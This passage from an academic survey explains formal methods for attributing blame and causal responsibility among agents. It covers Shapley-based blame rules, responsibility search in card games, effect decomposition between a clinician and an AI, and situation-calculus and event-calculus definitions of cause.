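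The assumption does make the calculation manageable. Once the program has fixed the coalition's strategies, the outsiders share a single aim and act like one decision maker, so finding the lowest probability of harm is an ordinary planning problem that takes polynomial time. There are exponentially many coalitions, but the program handles them one at a time and keeps only a running total, so it needs only polynomial memory and the overall problem is in PSPACE. Mu and Najib show only this upper limit, not that the problem is as hard as any other in PSPACE. The restriction to strategies that depend only on the current state is also a drawback, since an agent with a deadline may do better if it can keep track of the time.

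Mu and Najib also consider agents that care about being responsible. Each agent maximises its expected payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility, and the aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own. They prove that this problem is also in PSPACE when the outcome is that the system reaches or avoids some state. In their worked example, the cars brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625 when λ is 10. However, the example uses a formula that gives a crash probability of 0 when neither car brakes, whereas their earlier calculation gives 1. With the earlier probabilities and the same payoffs, added up in the ordinary way, the first car always brakes and the second never does. The second car gains so much from not braking that λ would have to exceed 24 to change its behaviour.

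### Blame as lost performance

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) measures blame by the return a team lost. The total loss Δ is the return of the best joint strategy minus the return of the strategies the agents followed. For a group S, the loss Δ(S) is how much the return would have risen if the members of S had switched to their best strategies while the other agents kept their original strategies.

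They compare five rules for turning these losses into blame. The table applies the rules to the cars on snow, with a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The loss is then 0.8 for the first car alone, 0.4 for the second alone and 0.88 for both.

| Rule | Blame for an agent | First car | Second car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | its own loss Δ(i) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
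| Shapley value | average of what it adds, over all orders of entry | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Banzhaf index | average of what it adds, with equal weight on every group | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Max-efficient rationality | as much blame in total as possible, with no group blamed for more than its own loss | at most 0.80 | at most 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Average participation | equal part of each group's loss, averaged over all groups | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

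Triantafyllou and colleagues get the same Shapley shares as Mu and Najib by a different calculation. Mu and Najib hold the coalition to its actual behaviour and let the other agents act as well as they can, while Triantafyllou and colleagues let the coalition act as well as it can and hold the others to their actual behaviour. The shares match because an agent adds the same amount when it joins a given coalition in one calculation as when it joins all the remaining agents in the other, and the Shapley average gives both cases equal weight.

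Average participation, a new rule, takes each group that contains the agent and divides the group's loss equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group. It then averages the results over all groups. Max-efficient rationality may not determine a unique division, as in this case, and then needs a way to break ties.

Triantafyllou and colleagues ask for seven properties. Three are close to the axioms Friedenberg and Halpern used: efficiency (the blame adds up to the loss), symmetry (equal contributors get equal blame) and strong monotonicity, here called contribution monotonicity. A rule is valid if the total blame never exceeds the loss, and rational if no group receives more blame than its own loss. Invariance means that agents who contribute nothing get no blame. Performance monotonicity, their own addition, requires that an agent never receive more blame for choosing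 a strategy that does at least as well, given what the others do.

| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |
| Rationality | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
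| Contribution monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Performance monotonicity | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

The Shapley value does not satisfy performance monotonicity. Suppose two rescue crews can each search north or south, and the number of people they can expect to save depends on both choices.

| | Crew 2 searches north | Crew 2 searches south |
|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 searches north | 10 | 0 |
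| Crew 1 searches south | 5 | 6 |

Suppose crew 1 mistakenly goes south. Crew 2 then does best by going south too, which saves six people instead of five. But the Shapley value assigns crew 2 blame for 2 of the lost lives if it goes south, and only 0.5 if it goes north. This is because going south would have been no help if crew 1 had chosen correctly, and half of the orders in which the crews can enter the calculation add to crew 2's blame for that reason. Average participation gives crew 2 a blame of 0.67 for going south and 1.17 for going north, and marginal contribution gives 0 for south and 1 for north.

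Mu and Najib's measure gives the same shares, so it has the same fault. An agent that puts enough weight on avoiding responsibility, as in their equilibrium, would go north and save fewer people.

No rule can avoid the problem without giving up something else. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity are incompatible. The crews' choices illustrate the conflict if the 5 in the table is changed to a 6. If both crews go south, neither could have done better alone, so symmetry and efficiency require each crew to receive 2 of the 4 units of blame. If crew 2 goes north instead, only crew 1's choice makes a difference, so invariance gives crew 2 no blame. But six people survive in both cases, so performance monotonicity requires crew 2's blame to be the same in both.

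One experiment tests this property in a sequential setting. Two agents control the same token on a grid where some squares carry penalties. The first agent steers, sometimes badly, and the second can override it by taking a penalty. The second agent plans its interventions using a model of the first, and Triantafyllou and colleagues varied how accurate that model was. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the second agent the least blame when its model was correct, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index gave it less blame for some incorrect models than for the correct one.

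Another experiment shows the drawback of using marginal contribution instead. Four agents move through a graph and receive a reward at each step only if at least m of them choose a certain action, but none of them chooses it. The total blame under each rule, as a multiple of the team's loss, follows directly from the definitions.

| Agents who must change | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Banzhaf index | Shapley value | Average participation |
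|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

Average participation looks like a reasonable compromise for small teams, but the total blame it assigns shrinks quickly when many agents have to change together. At least 91 of the 100 fishermen had to hold back to save the lake. Very few of the possible groups are that large, so the rule would assign only about two billionths of a billionth of the loss. Of the five rules, only the Shapley value assigns a useful amount of blame in cases like this, but it sometimes penalises agents for adapting to other people's mistakes.

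### When the strategies are uncertain

An investigator rarely knows the agents' strategies exactly and may have to estimate them from records of past behaviour. The simplest method is to apply a blame rule to the best estimate. In the experiments, this method typically blamed agents too much, and the excess grew with the error in the estimate.

Triantafyllou and colleagues offer two methods that are more cautious. One considers all the strategies that fit the evidence and applies the Shapley value to the ones with the highest return, so the total blame can't exceed the true loss, though an individual may still receive too much. Suppose crew 1 went south and crew 2 went north, but the investigator can't tell which way crew 2 went. The method assumes crew 2 went south, because that saves more people, and gives crew 2 a blame of 2 when the correct figure is 0.5.

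The other method finds the lowest blame for each agent separately, over all the strategies that fit. It gives 2 to crew 1 and 0.5 to crew 2. No agent can receive more blame than it would if the investigator knew everything. Triantafyllou and colleagues name this property after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The drawback is that half of the loss of 5 goes unassigned.

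In the experiments, the cautious version of average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge. The cautious Shapley value assigned more total blame but deviated further from its full-knowledge result. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small.

### From strategies to one history

Blame for lost performance concerns how well the agents' strategies do on average, but after an accident, people usually want to know which actions caused it. In 2022 Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore turned to studying actual causes in decentralized partially observable processes, using the definition that gave a better answer about the bodyguard and the poisoned wine.

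The probabilities in a planning model don't determine what would have happened in a particular case. If a treatment works for 70 per cent of patients, it might or might not have saved a patient who died without it. Triantafyllou and colleagues turn each probability into an equation with a random noise variable, and call the values of all these variables the context. The modeller can then work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently by changing the action and replaying the history in the same context. Different equations can fit the same probabilities but give different replays, so the modeller has to choose a type of equation.

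The definition of an agent's degree of responsibility adapts Chockler and Halpern's counting of changes. It divides the number of the agent's actions in a cause by the total number of actions in that cause and any further actions that must also change. The agent's degree is the largest such fraction.

Oddly, this can give a more determined agent a lower degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and would always use the second if he had not used the first. He poisons the water at the first chance. Saving the victim would require two changes to his actions, so his degree of responsibility is 1/2. A less determined assassin, who would have tried only once, gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting the further changes to an agent's own actions, which gives both assassins 1. Their measure also averages over all the causes of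 the outcome, using weights the user chooses.

The choice of weights matters because even a simple history can have many causes. In one five-round game of Goofspiel, all four players matched every prize card and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. The program found 19 minimal sets of changes, each to at most four actions, that would have made one team win. As the weights took more of this information into account, most of the responsibility shifted from one team member to the other.

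### Searching on a budget

The program found these sets by trying every alternative. In a game where each of two teammates makes ten choices, there are 6,195 ways to select one to four choices to change, and each choice may have several alternatives. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces the exhaustive search with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many paths and spends more time on the branches that have given good results so far.

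On each pass, the program picks a time step, then an agent, then an action different from the one the agent would otherwise have taken. It either stops there or adds another change. When it stops, it replays the game with those changes and the same luck to see whether the result is different. At each branching point it chooses the branch with the highest value of

average score + 2 × √(ln N / n)

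where N is the number of visits to the branching point and n is the number of visits to the branch. The second term sends the program back to branches it has rarely tried. Half of the weight in the score goes to the degree of responsibility found for one of the agents, who take turns, and the other half to how much closer the team came to winning.

The program also prunes the tree. Once a set of changes has altered the result, adding more changes to it can't produce a minimal set, so the program ignores all other sets that contain it. If it later finds a smaller set, it removes the larger one and subtracts the scores that came from it.

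Triantafyllou and Radanovic limited the number of steps of play that the program may simulate. They tested it on a team version of Goofspiel and on the card games Euchre and Spades. For each type of game and hand size, they took 50 games that the team had failed to win and ran the program ten times on each. With ten cards per player, the program always found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. An exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades.

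That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because an exhaustive search spends much of its time confirming that there is nothing left to find. A fairer comparison is with a brute-force search of the same tree that stops when it reaches the right answer. The new method needed nearly five times fewer steps than this search in one configuration and at least 30 per cent fewer in several others. The two performed almost equally in one configuration, and brute force did better on very small budgets in another. The new method beat random sampling throughout.

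For the largest hands, nobody could compute the exact degrees of responsibility. Triantafyllou and Radanovic instead planted mistakes in five of each agent's actions and searched only those actions, which gave a lower bound for each degree. The program reached these bounds in every run except those of Goofspiel with 13 cards, where it reached them 96 per cent of the time.

In real use nobody would know the right answer, and the program has no way to check whether it has found it. An agent's degree of responsibility may be too low because the program has not yet found a cause, or an agent may get responsibility for an action that made no difference because the program has found a set of changes but not the smaller set inside it. The program also uses the original counting rule, not the corrected one, so it would still give the more determined assassin a degree of 1/2.

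All of these results assume that the program is given the context. When it isn't, it samples ten contexts that fit the observed history, in proportion to their probability, and averages the degrees it computes in each. With 50,000 steps for each context, every agent's degree was within 0.25 of the correct value in over 75 per cent of runs. In Goofspiel with nine cards, every degree was within 0.15 in 86 per cent of runs. Degrees range from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.25 is the difference between half of the responsibility and three quarters of it. More computing time would not remove this error, because the observed history did not contain enough information about the luck involved. The error remained even when the program had enough steps to find the exact degrees in most of the sampled contexts.

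### Effects that pass through other agents

An action in a long sequence often causes harm by changing what other agents do next. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduces a measure of how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen set of agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to split an action's total effect among the agents and the later states of the environment.

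In the main example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. To separate the parts of this effect, one keeps the original treatment at step 10 but has the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have after the override. This raises the probability of success by 0.374. The other 0.446 comes from the different treatment's effect on the patient. The Shapley value then divides the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI.

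Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this to adjust blame according to what an agent could have foreseen. A clinician should know how a drug affects a patient but may have no idea how a new version of the AI will respond. If we leave out the part of the effect that passes through the AI, the clinician bears 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision. This is a useful refinement of blameworthiness, which otherwise treats the probability of harm as a single number.

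The test covered 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions that would each have made success at least 80 per cent likely. The separate effects through the clinician and the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95 per cent. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect. The clinician's share fell as the clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it.

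The method is less convincing for agents that give orders. In another experiment, a language model directed two actors who collected and delivered objects. When the researchers made one actor pick up a different object, the language model told that actor to deliver it to a different place. Yet the method gave the language model no share of the effect, because the calculation replays the actor's new movements, including those the language model ordered, and attributes them all to the actor. It would also give no share to a manager who acts only through subordinates.

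The calculations used 100 samples of the possible luck for each effect, on problems with few agents and at most a few dozen steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that larger problems could require too much computation.

### Teams of language-model agents

Developers now face these questions when a team of language-model agents fails at a task. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such teams, treats research on causes in sequential decisions, including work by Triantafyllou and colleagues, as a theoretical foundation for diagnosing these failures.

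The usual method is simpler than a search for actual causes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories (2026)* describes programs that delete or replace one step in a recorded run, rerun the steps after it and compare the results. Deleting a step that had a backup may show no effect, just as the simplest test of causation fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause, so one of the programs uses the Shapley value to detect steps that duplicate each other. *MACIE (2025)* replaces all of an agent's actions with a sequence drawn from a baseline strategy, lets the other agents react, and averages the outcome over many such sequences. If a new run does not reproduce the random events of the original, the comparison shows what would usually have happened, not what would have happened in that run.

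The answers are also hard to check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* argues that a failed run may have several plausible explanations, which may point to different steps and agents. It therefore has programs give a set of steps that may have caused the failure, with a reason for each, and compares the set with human experts' judgements. The drawn game of Goofspiel supports this view, because a full search found 19 ways to change the result even though the game was fully known.

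Some failures begin in the infrastructure rather than with an agent. *CausalLoss-Fin (2026)*, which studies losses made by financial agents, reports that three earlier methods change only the agents' steps and have no variable for an infrastructure fault. If a data feed fails and an agent trades on old prices, such a method can assign the loss only to something an agent did.

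## The case for first-order theories of action

Most models described so far list every agent, action and relevant fact in advance. In first-order logic, quantifiers let one rule cover all factories or all pedestrians. Some researchers therefore want to define causes, and eventually responsibility, in a full first-order language for actions and their effects.

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, argue that structural equations are too coarse to define actual causality. The equations contain no objects, relations or time. They use the same kind of variable for a lasting condition, such as a forest being on fire, and for a passing event, such as a lightning strike. They also represent both the presence and the absence of an event by giving a variable a value. Batusov and Soutchanski think this helps explain why researchers still disagree about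 the definition of causation, since two stories that differ in these respects can have identical equations.

### The situation calculus

Their language is the situation calculus, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed in 1969 and Raymond Reiter later developed. A situation is a sequence of actions starting from an initial situation, S₀. The term do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, so do(drop(C), do(pickup(C), S₀)) is the situation after a robot picks up an object C and drops it. Two different sequences are different situations even if they leave the world in the same state, so a situation always preserves the order of actions.

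A theory of a particular domain has three main parts. The first describes what is true in S₀. The second gives the preconditions of each action, for example that the robot can drop only what it is holding. The third consists of successor-state axioms, one for each property that can change, which state exactly when the property is true after an action. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, by Daxin Liu and Vaishak Belle, has this one for breakage:

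Broken(x) after a ⇔ (a = drop(x) and Fragile(x)) or (Broken(x) and a ≠ repair(x))

Everything on the right describes the situation before the action. In words, x is broken afterwards if the action was to drop x and x was fragile, or if x was already broken and the action was not to repair it. The axiom applies to every object. It also implies that no other action affects whether x is broken, so nobody has to list all the things that picking up a cup leaves unchanged. The rule about factories that structural equations could not express takes one line:

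FishDead after a ⇔ (a = dump(f, k) for some factory f and some k ≥ 15 kg) or FishDead

A program can answer a question about a later situation without building a table of states or a game tree. It rewrites the question as one about an earlier situation by replacing each property with the right-hand side of its axiom, which is called regression. Suppose the question is whether C is broken after the robot picks it up and drops it. By the axiom, C is broken if and only if it was fragile or broken just before the drop. Picking C up changes neither property, so the question becomes whether C was fragile or broken in S₀.

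### Achievement causes

Batusov and Soutchanski start from a history of actions and an outcome that was false at first and true at the end. The direct cause is the action that made the outcome true for the rest of the history. Regression gives the condition that had to hold just before that action for it to have this effect. They add the action's precondition to this condition and look for the direct cause of the combination. They repeat this until they reach the start of the history or a condition that no action brought about. The actions they find form a causal chain, and each is an achievement cause of the outcome.

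In the main example, an arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes, and a forest catches fire. Suppose first that the fire needs both the match and the lightning.

1. The outcome is that the forest is on fire. The ignition made this true, so it is the direct cause.
2. The ignition was possible only after both a match and a lightning strike. The lightning came second and completed this condition.
3. Just before the lightning, the only thing still required was that someone had dropped a match. The arsonist made this true.
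4. Before that, nothing further was required, so the chain ends.

All three events are causes, and they would be if the lightning had come first.

Now suppose either the match or the lightning is enough. The condition for ignition is then "match or lightning", which became true when the match fell. The chain contains the match and the ignition but not the lightning. If the lightning had struck first, the chain would contain the lightning instead of the match. This is a case of preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome before another can. The causal model of Suzy and Billy needed an extra variable for each rock's impact to handle such a case correctly, but here the order of events in the history is enough.

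If a story does not give the order of events, we can consider every order that fits it. Batusov and Soutchanski use this idea to connect their definition to Halpern and Pearl's. They translate a causal model into a theory whose actions compute the variables one at a time. They then prove that an event is a cause by itself on the Halpern–Pearl definition if and only if it is in the causal chain for every possible order, and that it is part of a cause if and only if it is in the chain for at least one order. When either the match or the lightning is enough, there are four possible orders. The match is in the chain for two of them and the lightning for the other two, so each is part of a cause and neither is a cause by itself.

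The richer language also distinguishes two stories that have the same structure when written as equations. In one, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and the victim drinks it and dies, but a backup would have poisoned it if the assassin had not. In the other, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right, but the tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. The assassin's action is in the causal chain because the coffee had to contain poison and the assassin put it there. For the train to arrive, it had to be on one track or the other after the fork, which would be true however the switch was set. Regression reduces this condition to something that is always true, so the chain ends before it reaches the switch and does not include the engineer's action.

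The outcome may also contain quantifiers, as in "block 1 is on top of something". Suppose there are infinitely many blocks, and a robot moves block 1 onto block 2 and then onto block 3. Only the first move caused this outcome. A causal model with a variable for each pair of blocks would need infinitely many variables.

Only actions in the history can be causes, which is a serious limitation for moral purposes. If a swimmer watches a child drown, the history contains no action by the swimmer, so the swimmer cannot count as having caused the death.

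Batusov and Soutchanski report no program or experiments. They cite Reiter's argument that, if the effects of actions are simple enough, regression adds at most a linear amount of computation to looking up basic facts about the initial state. They also point out that a program can always answer the questions if there are finitely many objects, although first-order reasoning is undecidable in general. They conclude that a broader definition of cause will need explicit time and simultaneous actions.

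### Whether a cause has to make a difference

This definition does not refer to what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Many philosophers and computer scientists think such counterfactuals are essential to causation, and people seem to consider them at least sometimes when they judge responsibility.

The question is awkward in the situation calculus, because removing one action may make later ones impossible. In 2007 Mark Hopkins and Judea Pearl translated causal models into the situation calculus and allowed histories with impossible actions. Batusov and Soutchanski show that this can lead to a contradiction. In their example, a robot puts block A on block B, then puts block C on B as well, which should be impossible because A is in the way, and finally moves C to the table. The theory then implies both that nothing is on B and that A is on B.

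Liu and Belle skip the impossible actions instead. On their definition, an opening part of a history is the cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. If one deletes that part, and skips any later action that has become impossible, the outcome is false at the end.
2. In the actual history, the outcome is true from the end of that part onwards.
3. No shorter opening part meets the first two conditions.

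For example, suppose a robot picks up a fragile object C, drops it, and then picks up another object, D. The first two actions are the cause of C breaking. Without them, the robot would only pick up D, and C would stay whole.

This is simpler than working backwards through a chain, but it handles preemption less well. Suppose the robot picks up C and then D. Batusov and Soutchanski count the first action as the cause of its holding C or D, while Liu and Belle count both actions together, because deleting only the first would leave the robot holding D. Liu and Belle admit that some people will find this counterintuitive, and note that the Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same answer in a model that ignores the order.

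Liu and Belle's definition is harder to defend in a longer example. The robot picks up C and drops it, then picks up D, makes D fragile by suddenly cooling it, and drops it too. The outcome is that C or D is broken. Under the definition, the cause includes picking up D, although C was already broken by then. The robot could not have cooled or dropped D without picking it up, so deleting that action removes the second way of reaching the outcome. Liu and Belle discuss this case as a limitation. Their definition can also include irrelevant early actions. If the robot had picked up D before touching C, that action would be part of the cause of C's being broken, because a cause must be an opening part of the history and so includes everything up to the decisive moment. Batusov and Soutchanski's chain would leave it out.

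Liu and Belle state that if a program could answer in a single step any question about what is true after a sequence of actions, it could find the cause in a history of n actions in time proportional to n log n, by repeatedly halving the range it searches. But halving is reliable only if every opening part of the history longer than the right one also passes the test, which is not always true. Suppose one assassin shoots a victim dead, a guard then unloads a second assassin's gun, and the second assassin pulls the trigger. The victim lives if one deletes only the first shot, but the second assassin kills him if one also deletes the unloading. Checking every opening part avoids this problem and takes time proportional to n². For the single-step answers, Liu and Belle suggest restricting the logic or assuming complete knowledge of the initial situation, so that one can use the programming language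 Prolog. They do not claim that their account is strictly better than others, but hope that its simplicity will help people who program robots in languages based on the situation calculus.

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026), a later reply, keeps the backward-looking kind of definition, shows that its causes pass a modified counterfactual test, and extends it to quantities that change continuously. In the paper's example, a nuclear reactor core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at second 5, the cooling system fails at second 15, someone measures the radiation at second 20, and someone repairs the pipe at second 26. The core heats by 35 degrees a second while only the pipe is broken and by 100 degrees a second with both faults, so it passes 1,000 degrees at second 22. The measurement was the last action before that moment, but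 it did not affect the temperature. The direct cause of the core reaching 1,000 degrees is the cooling failure, because it began the phase of heating in which that happened.

Suppose the repair had come at second 40 instead. Without the cooling failure, the rupture alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at second 35, so under the simple test the cooling failure made no difference. Here the preempted event, the rupture, came before the cause, which cannot happen when every change is instantaneous. Khan and colleagues therefore remove the cause together with every event that it preempted. They prove that, if no process was already changing the quantity at the start, this removal either prevents the outcome or makes the altered history impossible.

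This support is limited because the test finds the preempted events by applying the same definition of cause to the history without the original cause, so someone who doubts the definition has no reason to trust the test. The result also covers only direct causes of conditions on a single quantity. Khan and colleagues plan to study indirect causes and compound conditions next.

### When a team can coordinate

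A group's responsibility also depends on what its members could have done together. In logics of strategy, a group usually counts as having been able to prevent an outcome if it had a joint strategy that would have prevented it. As Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance argued in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (2007), this is not enough, because several joint strategies may work, and each member may choose a part from a different one. At the junction, for example, the cars collide if each driver decides to be the one who goes now.

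Game theorists have studied this problem in detail, but they normally assume a complete description of what every player believes, including what each believes about the others' beliefs. Outside investigators and the players themselves rarely have such a description. Ghaderi and colleagues want a definition that works with whatever facts are available.

Each agent starts with every strategy that it would know how to carry out, and discards a strategy if it has a better one. One strategy is better than another if the agent believes that the first succeeds whenever the second does, given the strategies its teammates have kept so far, and does not believe the reverse. All the agents repeat this without limit. The team is jointly able to achieve the goal if every combination of the remaining strategies would achieve it.

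Their examples use two agents, P and Q, who act once each, with P first. Each can either take a particular action, such as pressing a button, or do something else. Q sees what P does. Q does not know whether a fact F is true, but knows that P does. The agents have no agreed signals.

| Goal | If F is true | If F is false | Can they achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | P presses and Q does not | Q presses and P does not | yes |
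| Easier | Q does not press | Q presses | no |
| Easiest | Q does not press | Q presses, or neither does | yes |

With the strict goal, P has to press exactly when F is true, so Q can work out what to do from P's action. Only one plan works, and nobody can choose the wrong one.

With the easier goal, P's action no longer matters in itself, so P could press to signal either that F is true or that F is false. Either code would work if both agents used it, but neither is better than the other, so both remain and Q cannot tell which one P is using. Unlike a single agent, the team can therefore achieve the strict goal but not the easier one, even though anything that achieves the strict goal also achieves the easier one.

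The easiest goal takes two rounds of reasoning. If F is false, P can guarantee success by not pressing, so P discards every strategy in which it presses in that case. If P has not pressed, Q has nothing to gain by pressing, so Q discards strategies in which it does. In the second round, Q works out that P would press only if F were true, and that Q should not press in that case either. P works out that not pressing is now safe when F is true as well. The only strategies left are those in which neither agent ever presses, and they achieve the goal whether or not F is true.

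The definition does not require a full account of anyone's beliefs because the results are logical consequences of the facts that the modeller has stated. Adding more facts cannot overturn them. The drawback is that some questions may have no answer. If the modeller does not say whether Q knows F, the stated facts imply neither that the team can achieve the easier goal nor that it cannot.

For the strict goal, it is not enough for Q to believe correctly that P knows whether F is true. Q might still think that P believes F is false when P correctly believes it is true, and then the team may fail.

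Ghaderi and colleagues do not discuss responsibility, but their definition suggests a way to excuse groups that could not have coordinated. The excuse would depend on what the members knew, not on a cost of coordination as in Friedenberg and Halpern's formula. Whether a group is excused would still be hard to compute, because the definition refers to all possible strategies and to any number of rounds of elimination. Ghaderi and colleagues give no algorithm and leave automated verification and planning to future work. They add that simultaneous actions and actions with preconditions would be harder to include.

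### Simultaneous moves

The causal definitions in the situation calculus had a related gap, because they assumed that actions happen one at a time. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) combines one move from each agent at a time step into a single action, called a tick. Batusov and Soutchanski's method can then find the ticks that belong to the causal chain, but a tick may include moves that had nothing to do with the outcome.

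To remove these, Karimian and colleagues replace some of the moves in a tick with "wait", a move that has no effect. They look for minimal sets of moves, which are enough to bring about the result when everyone else waits and contain no smaller set that is also enough. Linking these sets from one step to the next gives a refined causal chain.

In their version of the bottle story, Suzy's stones are small and she needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy needs only one.

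| Step | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | picks up two stones | does something else |
| 1 | throws | picks up a stone |
| 2 | does something else | does something else |
| 3 | throws | throws |

The bottle breaks at step 3, and there are two complete chains, one made up of Suzy's three relevant moves and the other of Billy's two. This is overdetermination, in which more events contribute to an outcome than are needed to produce it. Similarly, if seven people vote for a candidate who needs six votes, each set of six votes is a separate cause. The treatment of preemption does not change. If Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle at step 2 and Billy throws at step 3, his throw is not part of any chain.

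A group is causally responsible if some complete chain contains a move other than waiting by each of its members. Oddly, when an outcome is overdetermined, every member of a group can be causally responsible while the group is not. Suzy and Billy are each causally responsible for the broken bottle, but not as a group, because no complete chain contains such moves by both. In the election, any six of the winner's seven supporters are causally responsible as a group, but all seven together are not.

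Karimian and colleagues then combine this with passive responsibility, a strategic kind in which the group could have avoided the outcome, given the others' strategies. Their example has two killers, a waiter and a guard. Each killer puts half a lethal dose of poison in a drink at the first step. The waiter serves the drink to the victim at the second step. If she had not, the second killer would have served it at the third. The guard could have stepped in before or while the drink was being served, but did nothing. The outcome is an attempted murder.

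| Group | Causally responsible | Strategically responsible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

The killers supplied the poison and could have withheld it. The waiter's move is in the causal chain, but the victim would have got the drink without her. The guard could have prevented the attempt, but doing nothing is not a cause on this definition. The example shows that neither kind of responsibility implies the other. Using both kinds also distinguishes the killers from the guard, which passive responsibility alone would not do. We need the same distinction in the earlier case of the man who pushes a child into a lake while 50 swimmers watch.

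The waiter's case is less convincing. Karimian and colleagues describe her as an innocent bystander, but their definitions do not depend on whether she knew about the poison. She avoids strategic responsibility because the second killer had a backup plan. Without it, she could have prevented the attempt by not serving the drink, and she would have both kinds of responsibility even if she knew nothing. By the same reasoning, the assassin whose backup was ready to poison the coffee is classified like the waiter, as having caused the death but not being strategically responsible for it. Beckers objected to a similar result in Frankfurt's case of Jones, the poisoner.

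Larger groups also pose a problem, because passive responsibility extends from a group to any larger group that contains it, as Karimian and colleagues acknowledge. Either killer alone could have prevented the attempt, because half a dose is not lethal. The first killer and the waiter together are therefore strategically responsible. They are also causally responsible, since their moves belong to the same chain. So the waiter belongs to a group with combined responsibility after all. Requiring the group to be as small as possible for strategic responsibility would exclude this case.

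In this framework, a group counts as able to avoid an outcome whenever a suitable joint strategy exists, which is a weaker condition than joint ability. The framework also does not divide responsibility among the group's members. Karimian and colleagues list knowledge, intentions and obligations as things to add, and suggest looking into the practical aspects later. They prove properties of their definitions but give no algorithm, running time or method for learning the axioms.

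### A smaller language that runs

In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) accept a more limited language in return for a program that anyone can download and run. They use the event calculus, another logic of actions and change, and write it in Answer Set Programming, in which a solver finds every set of facts that satisfies a list of rules. The modeller lists a finite number of events and time steps, and at most one agent acts at each step, so the model cannot represent two killers who add poison at the same moment.

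The model includes omissions. If an agent could have performed an action and did not, the program records the omission as a separate event, with causal effects opposite to those of the action. For example, failing to turn off a light causes the light to stay on. A guard who fails to step in can therefore be among the causes of an outcome, which was impossible in the other frameworks.

The program distinguishes four causal relations. An event causes or prevents something automatic, such as a fire, but it enables or excludes a choice by an agent. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat then harms Sam, John enabled Pat's action and Pat caused the harm. By default, causation does not pass through another person's choice. Anyone who thinks accomplices also cause the harm can change this by adding one rule.

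Once it has found a causal relation between a choice and an outcome, the program tests it against other ways the story could have gone. It asks four questions:

- If the agent had chosen differently and everyone else had made the same choices where possible, would the outcome have been different?
- Was there any way to reach the outcome without this choice?
- Would the outcome have been unavoidable without this choice?
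- Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable?

In one example, Paul finds an injured driver after a crash. He gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. Without the call, the driver would have recovered only partly, but Paul could then have brought about a full recovery by helping with muscle rehabilitation. By these tests, the first aid was crucial, because none of the five possible scenarios ends in recovery without it, but it did not guarantee recovery. The call guaranteed recovery at that point, but it was not crucial, because rehabilitation would also have worked.

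The answers can affect blame in different ways. A cook who lights an oven and leaves has made a fire unavoidable if they know that nobody else can get in to turn it off, but not if they expect the next baker to do so. Berreby and colleagues intend the answers to be used with whichever theory of responsibility the user prefers, so they do not combine them into a single verdict or degree.

The first question also has a different answer for the assassin with a backup. The program adds no new voluntary actions when it removes a choice, so without the assassin's choice, the backup does nothing and the victim lives. The assassin's choice therefore made a difference. This seems right for the assassin, but the same rule would count against the waiter, whose choice would also make a difference because the second killer would not serve the drink in her place.

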